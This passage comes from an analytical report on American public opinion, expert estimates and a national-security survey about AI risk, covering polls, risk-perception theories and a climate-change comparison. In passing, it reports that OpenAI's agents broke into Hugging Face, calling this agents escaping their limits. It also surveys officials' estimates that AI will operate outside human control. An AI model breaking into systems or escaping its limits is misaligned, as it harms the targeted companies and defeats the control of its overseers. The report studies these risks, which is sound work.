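We can roughly compare the 2026 polls with researchers' views, but only at the extremes. A quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25% or more. The share who thought it more likely than not must be smaller, and is probably much smaller. Yet 27% of Jain's voters called extinction alone likely, and 17% of Politico's respondents were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Some of the 17% may have clicked carelessly or wanted to register their anger at the industry. But if we take their answers at face value, they and the 7% who saw no risk hold views that few researchers share. The 61% who chose a significant, moderate or very small risk don't obviously disagree with the researchers.

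Ignorance alone doesn't seem to explain the higher ratings, because people who say they know more about AI aren't less worried. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that in a YouGov survey from late 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. People are poor judges of their own expertise, and worried people may read more about AI, which may also be true of the researchers Field surveyed. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if learning about AI reliably reassured people.

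The public seems to rate the dangers of AI higher than experts do on average. This excess worry is clearest among a minority who are sure of disaster. The direct evidence for a gap between experts and the public as a whole comes from two ageing studies, whose expert samples were small and self-selected.

### Ranking: which dangers come first

The public does better at ranking the dangers. The Pulse of NH reports that 73% of Americans in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Job losses came next at 65%, followed by people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%). Extinction came last at 33%.

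Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters and experts ranked AI risks in much the same order. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely but more damaging than economic or ethical ones. The main exception was misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, which voters ranked higher than experts did for both likelihood and damage.

Later surveys also suggest that the public and AI researchers broadly agree about which harms are most worrying. YouGov's respondents in spring 2026 were more worried about misleading fake video and audio than about any of the other 14 possible harms listed, with 63% very concerned. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed were also more concerned about false information than about powerful AI with badly set goals. Among people asked to choose in the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous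 AI agents doing so. The AI researchers Cybernews polled in October also named malicious use most often as the main danger of the next decade.

Evidence that criminals use AI for fraud and cyberattacks is among the strongest there is, yet only 39% of YouGov's respondents were very concerned about AI helping criminals, which ranked fourteenth of the 15 harms. By October, hacking topped the ABC/Post/Ipsos list. News over the summer that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face may have raised concern, but the polls also differed. YouGov's phrase, "the facilitation of criminal activities", is vague, while hacking a secure computer system is easy to picture, and the ABC/Post/Ipsos list was shorter and left out fake videos. Nobody can separate the effect of the news from the effect of the more vivid question.

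Jobs are the clearest example of public worry going beyond the evidence. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign workers and 60% for illegal immigration, according to CNA. Studies had found little effect on overall employment so far, though some had found job losses among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Voters may be thinking about the next ten years, however, and studies of past employment can't disprove that worry.

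The public's ranking of AI risks matches experts' fairly well when experts rank by likelihood. It also seems to match when they rank by severity, but the only evidence for that is Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study.

### Timing: does worry move with the evidence?

The statistics site Our World in Data notes that few polls repeat the same question about AI over several years. YouGov has the longest American series on extinction. YouGov (2023) asked its question about the end of the human race in April 2023, and another YouGov poll (2023) repeated it that November. Since late 2024, the firm has also asked whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative.

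| YouGov survey | Adults asked | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | No figure |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | No figure |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | No figure | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | 47% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | 46% |

Public concern about extinction from AI has not risen steadily with AI capability. Over three years, concern fell by ten points and then returned almost exactly to where it began. Over the same period, the length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from a few minutes to about 12 hours.

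Most of the individual changes are too small to interpret. The recent surveys each have a margin of error of about four points, so two results have to differ by five or six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall from 46% to 36% is well above that threshold, and the rise from 37% to 43% only just reaches it. The last rise, from 43% to 45%, is too small on its own to distinguish from chance.

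The fall in public concern is the hardest finding to reconcile with the view that the public follows the experts. Between 2023 and December 2024, the average estimate in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers rose by about two points. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who were concerned fell from 43% to 36%.

Even the figures in this series aren't perfectly comparable. In April 2023 the question was the last of three, according to YouGov. In the 2026 results it is number 30, after items on lost jobs, harmful weapons and whether people trust AI to make decisions about deadly force. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had spent several minutes thinking about what AI might do to them before the question about extinction, which might have raised the 2026 figure.

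The rise in early 2025 was also oddly uniform across different concerns. YouGov reports that between March and June, the share of Americans who were very concerned rose by five points each for fake videos, dependence on technology, lost creativity and fewer face-to-face meetings, and by six points for extinction. It is hard to think of any evidence that could bear equally on all five. A general souring towards AI would explain the pattern, and so would a slightly more pessimistic sample. Nine months later, each of the first four figures was within a point of its June level.

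#### Had people already expected the progress?

Public worry can stay flat even if people are following the evidence. Someone who already expected rapid progress in 2023 had no reason to become more worried when it arrived.

But most Americans don't seem to have expected rapid progress. In spring 2026, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at various kinds of work and how it would compare in ten years. For creating software, 54% said AI was already at least as good as people, and 55% thought it would be in a decade. For scientific research, the figures were 43% and 47%. So the public expected ten years to make little difference, at a time when models were improving markedly every few months. This is one of the few beliefs about AI in the polls that can be checked, and it already looks doubtful. It may also explain why capability results don't change how worried people are, since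 many people may not have heard about the progress or may not believe it will continue.

#### What did change

Worries closer to everyday life have changed more than the fear of extinction. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in both 2025 and 2026 whether AI would reduce job opportunities. Reuters and Ipsos also repeated some of their questions, and UDN's *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026), a Taiwanese account of their October poll, reports how views on AI in war changed.

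| Repeated question | Pollster | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| The US government should not use AI to choose military targets | Reuters/Ipsos, in UDN | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
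| Concerned about losing one's own job, hours or pay to AI | YouGov, workers only | 35%, July 2023 | 36%, March–April 2026 |

Worry about AI's effect on the environment also grew. About two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about it in September 2026, up from about half in 2025, according to an Associated Press poll reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

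People have become much more pessimistic about jobs in general but no more worried about their own. Only 2% of YouGov's respondents in 2026 said they had lost work, hours or pay to AI. Perhaps people judge their own prospects by experience and everyone else's by the news.

The Reuters/Ipsos question on humankind's future gives the best before-and-after comparison. The second poll surveyed 3,526 registered voters after the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings, with a margin of error of two points. The share who thought AI could endanger humankind had barely changed. The same poll found an eight-point change on military targeting, so it could detect a shift in opinion.

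The question's weakness is the word "could". A voter who thought the chance of disaster was 2% in 2025 and 20% in 2026 would have said yes both times. The question detects people who switch from thinking disaster impossible to thinking it possible, but not those who already thought it possible and became more afraid. Asking voters for a probability would detect both.

Other polls from September give mixed evidence on whether opinion changed that month. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports another Reuters/Ipsos survey, in which 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In the same survey, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since the question was first asked in March. That was only three points above August's figure, and with 1,277 respondents the difference could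 easily be due to chance. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) points the other way. It covers a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Another YouGov article from September reported the 19-point rise since 2023 in the share of liberals concerned about extinction, with almost no change among conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and nobody else changed their mind, that rise would lift the national share concerned about extinction by about five points, to just over 50%. But the rise among liberals could have happened at any time since 2023.

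#### Why different polls can't make a trend

Filling the gaps in these series with other polls would create implausible swings. A chart combining Jain's June poll, Quinnipiac's September poll and the ABC/Post/Ipsos October poll would show fear nearly tripling over the summer and then falling sharply within days.

Even results from a single pollster can be hard to compare, because the questions vary. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general. In September the question was about human survival and the figure was 73%, so the difference may not reflect a fall in concern. The share who were very concerned was 38% both times.

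Public worry about extinction did not change in step with the evidence from 2023 to spring 2026. The data since then are too sparse and contradictory to tell whether the incidents and warnings of summer 2026 changed that pattern. Worry about jobs and military uses clearly grew between 2025 and 2026, though worry about jobs grew faster than the evidence of harm.

### Salience: worried, but voting on other things

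In Jain's data, expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to whether voters treated AI as a priority. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did list AI, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among all the other voters, about one in 18 listed it. The published figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger.

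People have opinions about what to do about AI even though the issue has low salience. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Answers also depend on the options a poll offers. When Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing development, 48% chose a pause and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted slower development without a halt. Many of Politico's 48% might have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one. Politicians can learn from these results that voters would approve of regulation, but not whether many would change their vote to get it.

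That could change quickly. Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls had shown that ending Roe v. Wade was unpopular but had given little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it in 2022. He expects views of AI to shift in the same way if the dangers stop being theoretical. The comparison is reasonable, but the ruling changed the law for millions of people on a single day, and everyone knew who was responsible. Job losses spread over several years would involve no such sudden change, and nobody would be so clearly responsible. Jain's poll finished on 3 June, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't show whether an incident that harmed a company, but nobody the voters knew, was enough to make AI a higher priority for them.

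## Why do people's fears depart from technical estimates of risk?

Many Americans say AI frightens them, yet few treat it as a top political issue, and about as many feared extinction in spring 2026 as in spring 2023. Researchers have tried since the 1970s to explain why public fears differ from technical estimates, but they have mostly studied nuclear power, chemicals and the climate, and have studied AI much less. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, found that familiarity, trust and privacy influence how risky people think such AI is, but that few researchers had studied how those views form. Anyone explaining fear of frontier AI therefore has to borrow theories from other hazards and check them against the polls.

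A technical estimate usually multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would cause. By that measure, one certain death is as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths, but most people see a difference between them. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) attribute some of the disagreement between the public and technical estimates to errors of judgement, and some to reasonable concerns that the multiplication leaves out, such as whether people chose the risk and whether they can influence it.

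### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked experts, students and members of two local groups to rate the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Participants also rated each one on nine characteristics, including whether people face the danger voluntarily and whether it could kill many people at once. These characteristics tend to fall into two groups, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread dangers that feel catastrophic, fatal and hard to control. Unfamiliar dangers are new, or even scientists understand them poorly. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale on every characteristic. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) presented such research as a guide for regulators, whose well-meant policies may fail if they don't understand how people judge danger.

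In *The perception gap*, Slovic (2012) notes that Americans consider nuclear power and nuclear waste very risky but worry much less about medical X-rays and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into houses. Most radiation experts consider nuclear power and waste less dangerous than the public does, and X-rays and radon more dangerous. Slovic attributes part of this gap to how much people trust those who manage the danger.

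People can dread a hazard and still consider the number of deaths when they judge its risk. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) reanalysed data from Slovic's team and found that ratings of risk correlated with expected deaths, but ratings of dread did not. If the same is true of AI, asking people how concerned they are may mostly measure dread, while asking how likely extinction is may get something closer to an estimate. That could be partly why far more Americans say they are concerned about extinction than call it likely.

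Extinction through AI would score close to the worst possible on these scales because it would kill everyone, nobody has agreed to the risk, and the people building the systems don't fully understand them. The theory predicts high concern. It also predicts little change in concern, because a better score on a coding test doesn't make extinction more dreadful. But the share of Americans who feared it fell by ten percentage points between April 2023 and late 2024, contrary to that prediction. The theory also doesn't explain why frightened people vote on other issues.

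People often think a technology is safer if they find it useful. Brauner and colleagues trace this pattern through studies of several technologies. Dolan (2025) reports in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* that usefulness influenced people's overall judgements of AI more than fear of harm did. If usefulness reassures people, they should have become calmer as chatbots became more useful, yet fear of extinction rose again after 2024. Perhaps people don't connect the chatbots they use for everyday tasks with AI that might escape human control.

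### How warnings grow louder or fade

Kasperson and colleagues wanted to know why some minor accidents cause uproar while far deadlier habits don't. They compare society to a stereo receiver. Scientists, reporters, campaigners, public agencies and friends strengthen or weaken the signals from an event as they pass them on. The signals grow stronger when there is a lot of information about the event, when experts dispute the facts, when the story is dramatic and when it calls up a powerful image such as a mushroom cloud. People's reactions can then do harm of their own, which leads to more news coverage.

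The radioactivity released in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, was thought unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter regulation of the industry. The damage from a food scare can also spread across an industry. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by over 25% and they lost sales too. People can also underreact to a risk, as they did for many years to smoking and to driving without a seat belt.

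An accident can frighten people because of what it seems to reveal about the future. A train crash may kill many passengers without changing anyone's opinion of trains, whereas a small accident at a poorly understood laboratory suggests that nobody is in control. By this reasoning, the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face should have made people much more afraid. Yet the share of voters who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could endanger humankind barely moved. The question was a coarse measure of fear, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory.

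The framework's bigger problem is that it can explain both rising and flat fear, by saying that society amplified the signal in the first case and damped it in the second. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. They drew on existing studies and collected no new data to test it.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. But in polls about AI, fewer Americans feared extinction in late 2024 than in 2023, though nobody had shown in the meantime that AI was safe, so at least some fear seems to fade on its own.

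### Cascades of belief

Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk for society to distort. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein are much readier to call public fears mistaken. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), they start from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They argue that this shortcut can combine with social pressure to spread a belief through a whole population.

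Suppose a few parents say that a playground's rubber surface is making children ill. Another parent, who knows nothing about rubber, believes them because they seem to know more than she does. When a belief spreads from person to person this way, Kuran and Sunstein call it an informational cascade. A father who doubts the story agrees anyway because he doesn't want to look careless, which makes him part of a reputational cascade. Each parent who agrees makes the danger easier to bring to mind, so the next parent finds it more plausible.

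Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start such cascades on purpose. They think these campaigns can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. They also consider it rational to follow other people when you know little yourself. Their main evidence is a set of American case histories, including the toxic waste site at Love Canal and the scare over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples. They chose scares that had taken off, so their cases can't show how often a campaign fails to start a cascade.

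Applied to AI, Kuran and Sunstein's theory predicts a sudden surge of fear after a vivid event, with people's views converging as the fear spreads. YouGov's national figures show no such surge up to spring 2026. The theory also allows for local cascades, which stay within one social group, and the 19-point rise since 2023 in the share of American liberals who fear extinction could be one. A pollster could check this by randomly assigning liberals to a live interviewer or an anonymous online form. If many were only saying they were afraid to fit in, the online group should report less fear.

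Cultural values may also explain the difference between liberals and conservatives. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticised Sunstein's approach to risk and argued that people's cultural values shape what they believe about danger. In their view, fights over regulation are partly about whose values the law should endorse, and expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. Two voters with different values could therefore read the same report about AI and draw opposite conclusions. But values usually change slowly, and in 2023 liberals were slightly less worried about extinction than conservatives, so something else must explain the change since then.

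### Limited worry, distant danger and nothing to do

People may have a limited capacity for worry, so that a new fear pushes out an old one. Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, found that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the economic collapse of 2008 each helped lower American concern about the climate. This evidence is indirect because they didn't measure anyone's total worry. People may also turn against climate rules in a recession because they fear the cost.

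Jain's poll, in which voters who fear AI still put inflation first, is weak evidence that people have a limited capacity for worry. The poll let voters choose only two issues, so most concerns had to be left out however much people could worry. YouGov also found that Americans grew more worried about several harms from AI at once in early 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit.

Psychological distance makes a danger feel less pressing when it seems far off, abstract or likely to happen to someone else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give related reasons why warnings of extinction haven't produced a lasting public movement. They say that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, have nothing in their own lives to connect the danger to, and underestimate exponential growth.

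People easily underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI model can do a task that takes a person an hour, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every four months. After one year it can do eight-hour tasks, a gain of seven hours. Someone who adds another seven hours for each following year will expect 22-hour tasks after three years, but the true figure is 512 hours. Many Americans may be making a similar mistake, since they told YouGov that AI would be barely better at creating software in ten years than it already was.

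Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. As advocates who want the public to act, they have good reason to find out which messages work, but they also have a stake in the answer. People's reactions to a message in a survey are also weak evidence that they would join a campaign.

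The polls on jobs fit the idea of distance quite well, since people are much gloomier about jobs in general than about their own. The idea explains attitudes to extinction less well, because extinction would include the respondent. Distance can explain why people don't vote on extinction risk, but it would also lead us to expect less stated concern than the polls find.

People may also give AI a low priority because they can't see what to do about it. Someone who fears burglars can buy a better lock, but a person worried about losing control of AI can do little more than write to a senator. This explanation seems very plausible and fits the combination of high concern and low salience better than most alternatives, but the polls don't test it. Researchers could test it by telling a random half of a sample about a specific AI bill their representative will soon vote on, then checking whether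 more of that half choose AI as a top issue.

### The closest tested parallel

Climate change tests several of these ideas at once, because Americans' concern about it rose and fell sharply while the science grew steadily firmer. Gallup found that 26% worried "a great deal" about global warming in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*. The sociologists Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to explain such swings between 2002 and 2010 in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*.

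The researchers first combined 74 surveys, in which six polling organisations had put 14 questions to 84,086 people, into a single measure of concern. Their method, devised by the political scientist James Stimson, compares the answers to each question only with earlier answers to the same question. If the share calling climate change a "serious problem" rises from 40% to 44%, and the share calling it a "major threat" in another firm's polls rises from 30% to 33%, both have grown by a tenth, so the index grows by about a tenth. This avoids the false swings that come from joining different AI polls into one series.

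The index stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005 and peaked at about 53 in 2007, according to *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), Ohio State University's account of the study. It fell below 45 by the end of 2008, rose briefly in 2009, then returned to its old level. The researchers compared these changes with six sets of possible causes, which Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013) lists in detail.

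| Possible cause | What the researchers counted | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | Press statements, votes and hearings in Congress | Largest |
| The economy | Unemployment, national output and the oil price | Second largest |
| Media coverage | Stories on network television news, in *The New York Times*, and in three news magazines | Clear, but coverage mostly followed politicians and the economy |
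| Advocacy | Stories in environmental and conservative magazines, and mentions of the film *An Inconvenient Truth* | Mostly small, apart from the film |
| Scientific information | Articles in the journal *Science*, stories in popular science magazines and major assessments | None from the journal, slight from the rest |
| Extreme weather | Heat, heavy rain, drought and a combined index | None nationally |

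Statements by Democrats in Congress calling for action raised concern, and Republican votes against environmental laws lowered it. Concern peaked when the parties were closest and Republicans such as John McCain were working with Democrats on climate bills. Brulle later told an interviewer that there was "no relationship" between scientific information and concern, a slightly stronger claim than his paper's finding of a minimal effect.

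The model explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern, but some of that fit may be luck, because the researchers had assembled about 18 measures to explain only 36 quarters of data over nine years. When they added the previous quarter's level of concern to the model, none of the causes remained statistically significant. They argue that this addition can wrongly hide real effects, and they cite statisticians who agree. Still, the ranking of causes depends on whether it is included. Politicians also read polls, so a senator may speak up about the climate because voters are already worried.

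If political leaders have the same influence over fear of AI, liberals' and conservatives' views should diverge when their leaders disagree, and they have diverged. A national average hides much of that change, so leaders' influence is the most promising explanation of the flat trend. However, nobody has yet compared the number of politicians' statements about AI with the polls.

The comparison with climate change is limited in several ways. Climate scientists largely agreed, so voters who trusted them had a clear message to follow, but AI experts don't offer one. The heads of AI companies have warned the public about their own products, whereas the researchers did not measure warnings from the industry that caused the problem. Floods and droughts also occur naturally, so one bad storm is little evidence of climate change, but an AI agent breaking into a company has no natural counterpart.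 The study also left out cable news, and where people get their news has changed a great deal since 2010.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers. The committee still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

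Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced by gender and ideology. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each person outside the control group saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. The control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

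Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how great their impact would be. The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
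|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | No figure | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | No figure | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | No figure | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | No figure | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did, by 0.42 points. That fall only narrowly missed significance after the correction, but it didn't appear again in Study 3, which had more participants and asked them to rate several statements about each type of outcome instead of one picked at random. People in Study 3 also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

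This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about misinformation. It also counts against a strict limit on how much people can worry, at least about dangers from AI. However, participants answered right after seeing headlines just once, and they did not have to choose between the risks. Months of heavy coverage might have a different effect.

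A committee that has time for five hearings and spends three on loss of control has only two left for everything else, however much its members care about bias and fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Testing whether talk of extinction distracts officials from present risks would mean counting hearings, staff and money before and after extinction became a popular subject. Present risks could also distract officials from long-term ones, since a hearing on fake videos uses time that a committee could have spent on loss of control.

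### Which explanations survive

Dread is the best explanation of why so many people say they are concerned. Decades of evidence from other technologies support it, and AI has nearly all the features that made people fear nuclear power. But the theory was designed to compare one hazard with another, so it can't explain changes over time on its own.

The influence of political leaders is the best candidate for explaining changes in people's fears. Statistical evidence on attitudes to climate change supports it, and it fits the growing gap between liberals and conservatives, but it has not been tested on AI. A national cascade fits badly with the polls up to spring 2026, although a cascade among liberals is possible. The idea that society amplifies or dampens warnings has not been ruled out, mainly because it is so hard to disprove.

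Low salience is the least understood part of the pattern. It could arise because people can worry about only so much at once, because the risk feels distant, or because they have no way to act on it. For AI, all three explanations remain conjecture, and each implies a different prediction. If people's capacity for worry is limited, AI should rise on voters' lists of concerns when inflation falls. If distance matters most, AI should rise when people voters know lose their jobs to it. If voters lack a way to act, AI should rise when a candidate gives them something to vote for.

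In the experiments, five headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, but the Reuters/Ipsos figure did not change after a summer of alarming news in 2026. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins found that the effects of communication on climate concern were short-lived, and the same may be true of AI. Hoes and Gilardi could test this by questioning the same people again a month later.

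## What do policymakers and national security professionals know and believe?

Most surveys ask officials for their opinions on AI without testing what they know. An official who sees little danger of losing control of AI might never have heard the argument for that danger, or might know the argument well and reject it, and the answers don't show which. A briefing could change the mind of someone new to the subject, but it would tell a well-read sceptic nothing new.

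Officials are also hard to survey. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said her institute had found the national security community very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

### A survey of national security professionals

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 people conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. About 87% were current or former US government staff, with a median of ten years' service. Of these, nearly half had served in the Department of Defense, a third in the Executive Office of the President and 17% in Congress. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired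 generals.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. It therefore had an interest in the finding that security officials are worried. IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which had no obvious stake in the result.

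| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median best guess 2032; 63% said by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75%; 87% said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 40% said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% |
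| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said under 1% |
| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35% said under 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The median respondent put the probability of loss of control at 33%. The Institute for Security and Technology's own press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. At the launch, the lead author said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but someone who gives a one-in-three chance thinks it probably won't. A quarter of the respondents gave 75% or more and another quarter gave 15% or less, so the median doesn't describe a shared view.

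Respondents may also have imagined different events. The press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is as strict as Bengio and colleagues' definition. The report's summary mentions only AI that operates outside human control. One officer might count an army that can no longer plan without software, while another might count only an AI agent that resists attempts to stop it. The sample included both worries, since 39% of respondents put humans gradually ceding agency to AI among their top three threats to national security.

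Most respondents don't seem to expect a loss of control over AI to kill millions of people. The median respondent put the chance of losing control within a decade at one in three, but put the chance of a catastrophe with over 10 million deaths at under 5%, even over a period more than twice as long. Respondents also seem less worried about extinction than the AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey, whose median estimate was 10%. But the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment, which may explain much of the difference.

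Policymakers and national security professionals expect powerful AI sooner than most experts do. Their median date for AGI-like systems, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that same spring, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050. AI Impacts calculated a date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence from its latest survey, and 2047 from its 2023 survey. The definitions differ, though probably not by enough to explain an 18-year gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but one of their two comparisons is with a question about "weakly general" AI, which is a less demanding standard.

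The exact dates and probabilities deserve some caution, because some respondents evidently had little practice with probability forecasts. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AGI arriving. Seventeen people put these years in an impossible order, such as a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2032. Another two gave them in exactly reverse order. The researchers corrected the two reversed answers and kept only the middle date from the other 17.

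#### What the 61% means

IST's best-publicised finding is that 61% of respondents rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. The researchers asked everyone to choose a range for the probability of catastrophe and a range for the highest probability that society should accept. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine chose the same range for both and 22 put the risk lower.

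The 61% combines the 25 respondents whose risk estimate was in a higher range than their limit with the nine who chose the same range for both. But someone who estimates a 2% risk and would accept 4% chooses "1% to under 5%" both times, although she thinks the risk is acceptable. The 25 alone, or 45%, are therefore the firmer figure. The 34 people in the combined group are less than a third of the full sample, so the report's foreword is wrong to call them a majority of respondents. The remaining respondents didn't endorse the risk, however, and many were too uncertain to name a limit.

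### Whom the sample describes

IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and offered each person $150. Just under a third completed the survey, which is a good response rate. But 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. The survey therefore describes the part of the American security community that already deals with AI, and can't show what a typical colonel or ambassador believes.

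Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge in their methods chapter that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI important. Elsewhere, though, they call it a cross-section of the US security establishment, and the foreword suggests that its size guarded against bias. A bigger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for bias in whom the researchers invited.

The other weaknesses are smaller. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, and people may favour options near the top of a list. This could have affected the ranking of threats, in which 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, but not the estimates of the probability of losing control, which respondents typed in. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have wanted to sound sensible.

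The survey's timing probably matters more. It opened soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Respondents had seen evidence that AI was becoming more capable, but not the summer's clearest example of agents escaping their limits. IST could measure how much the incident changed their estimates by surveying the same people again.

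### What insiders say about their superiors

The researchers also asked respondents to describe the most significant gap in the security community's understanding of AI. Many named a lack of technical knowledge among senior officials. They said the government couldn't test AI systems itself, so it had to rely on the companies selling them. One worried that this would let companies "shape policy in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest". Others said their colleagues wrongly assumed they had time to prepare. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

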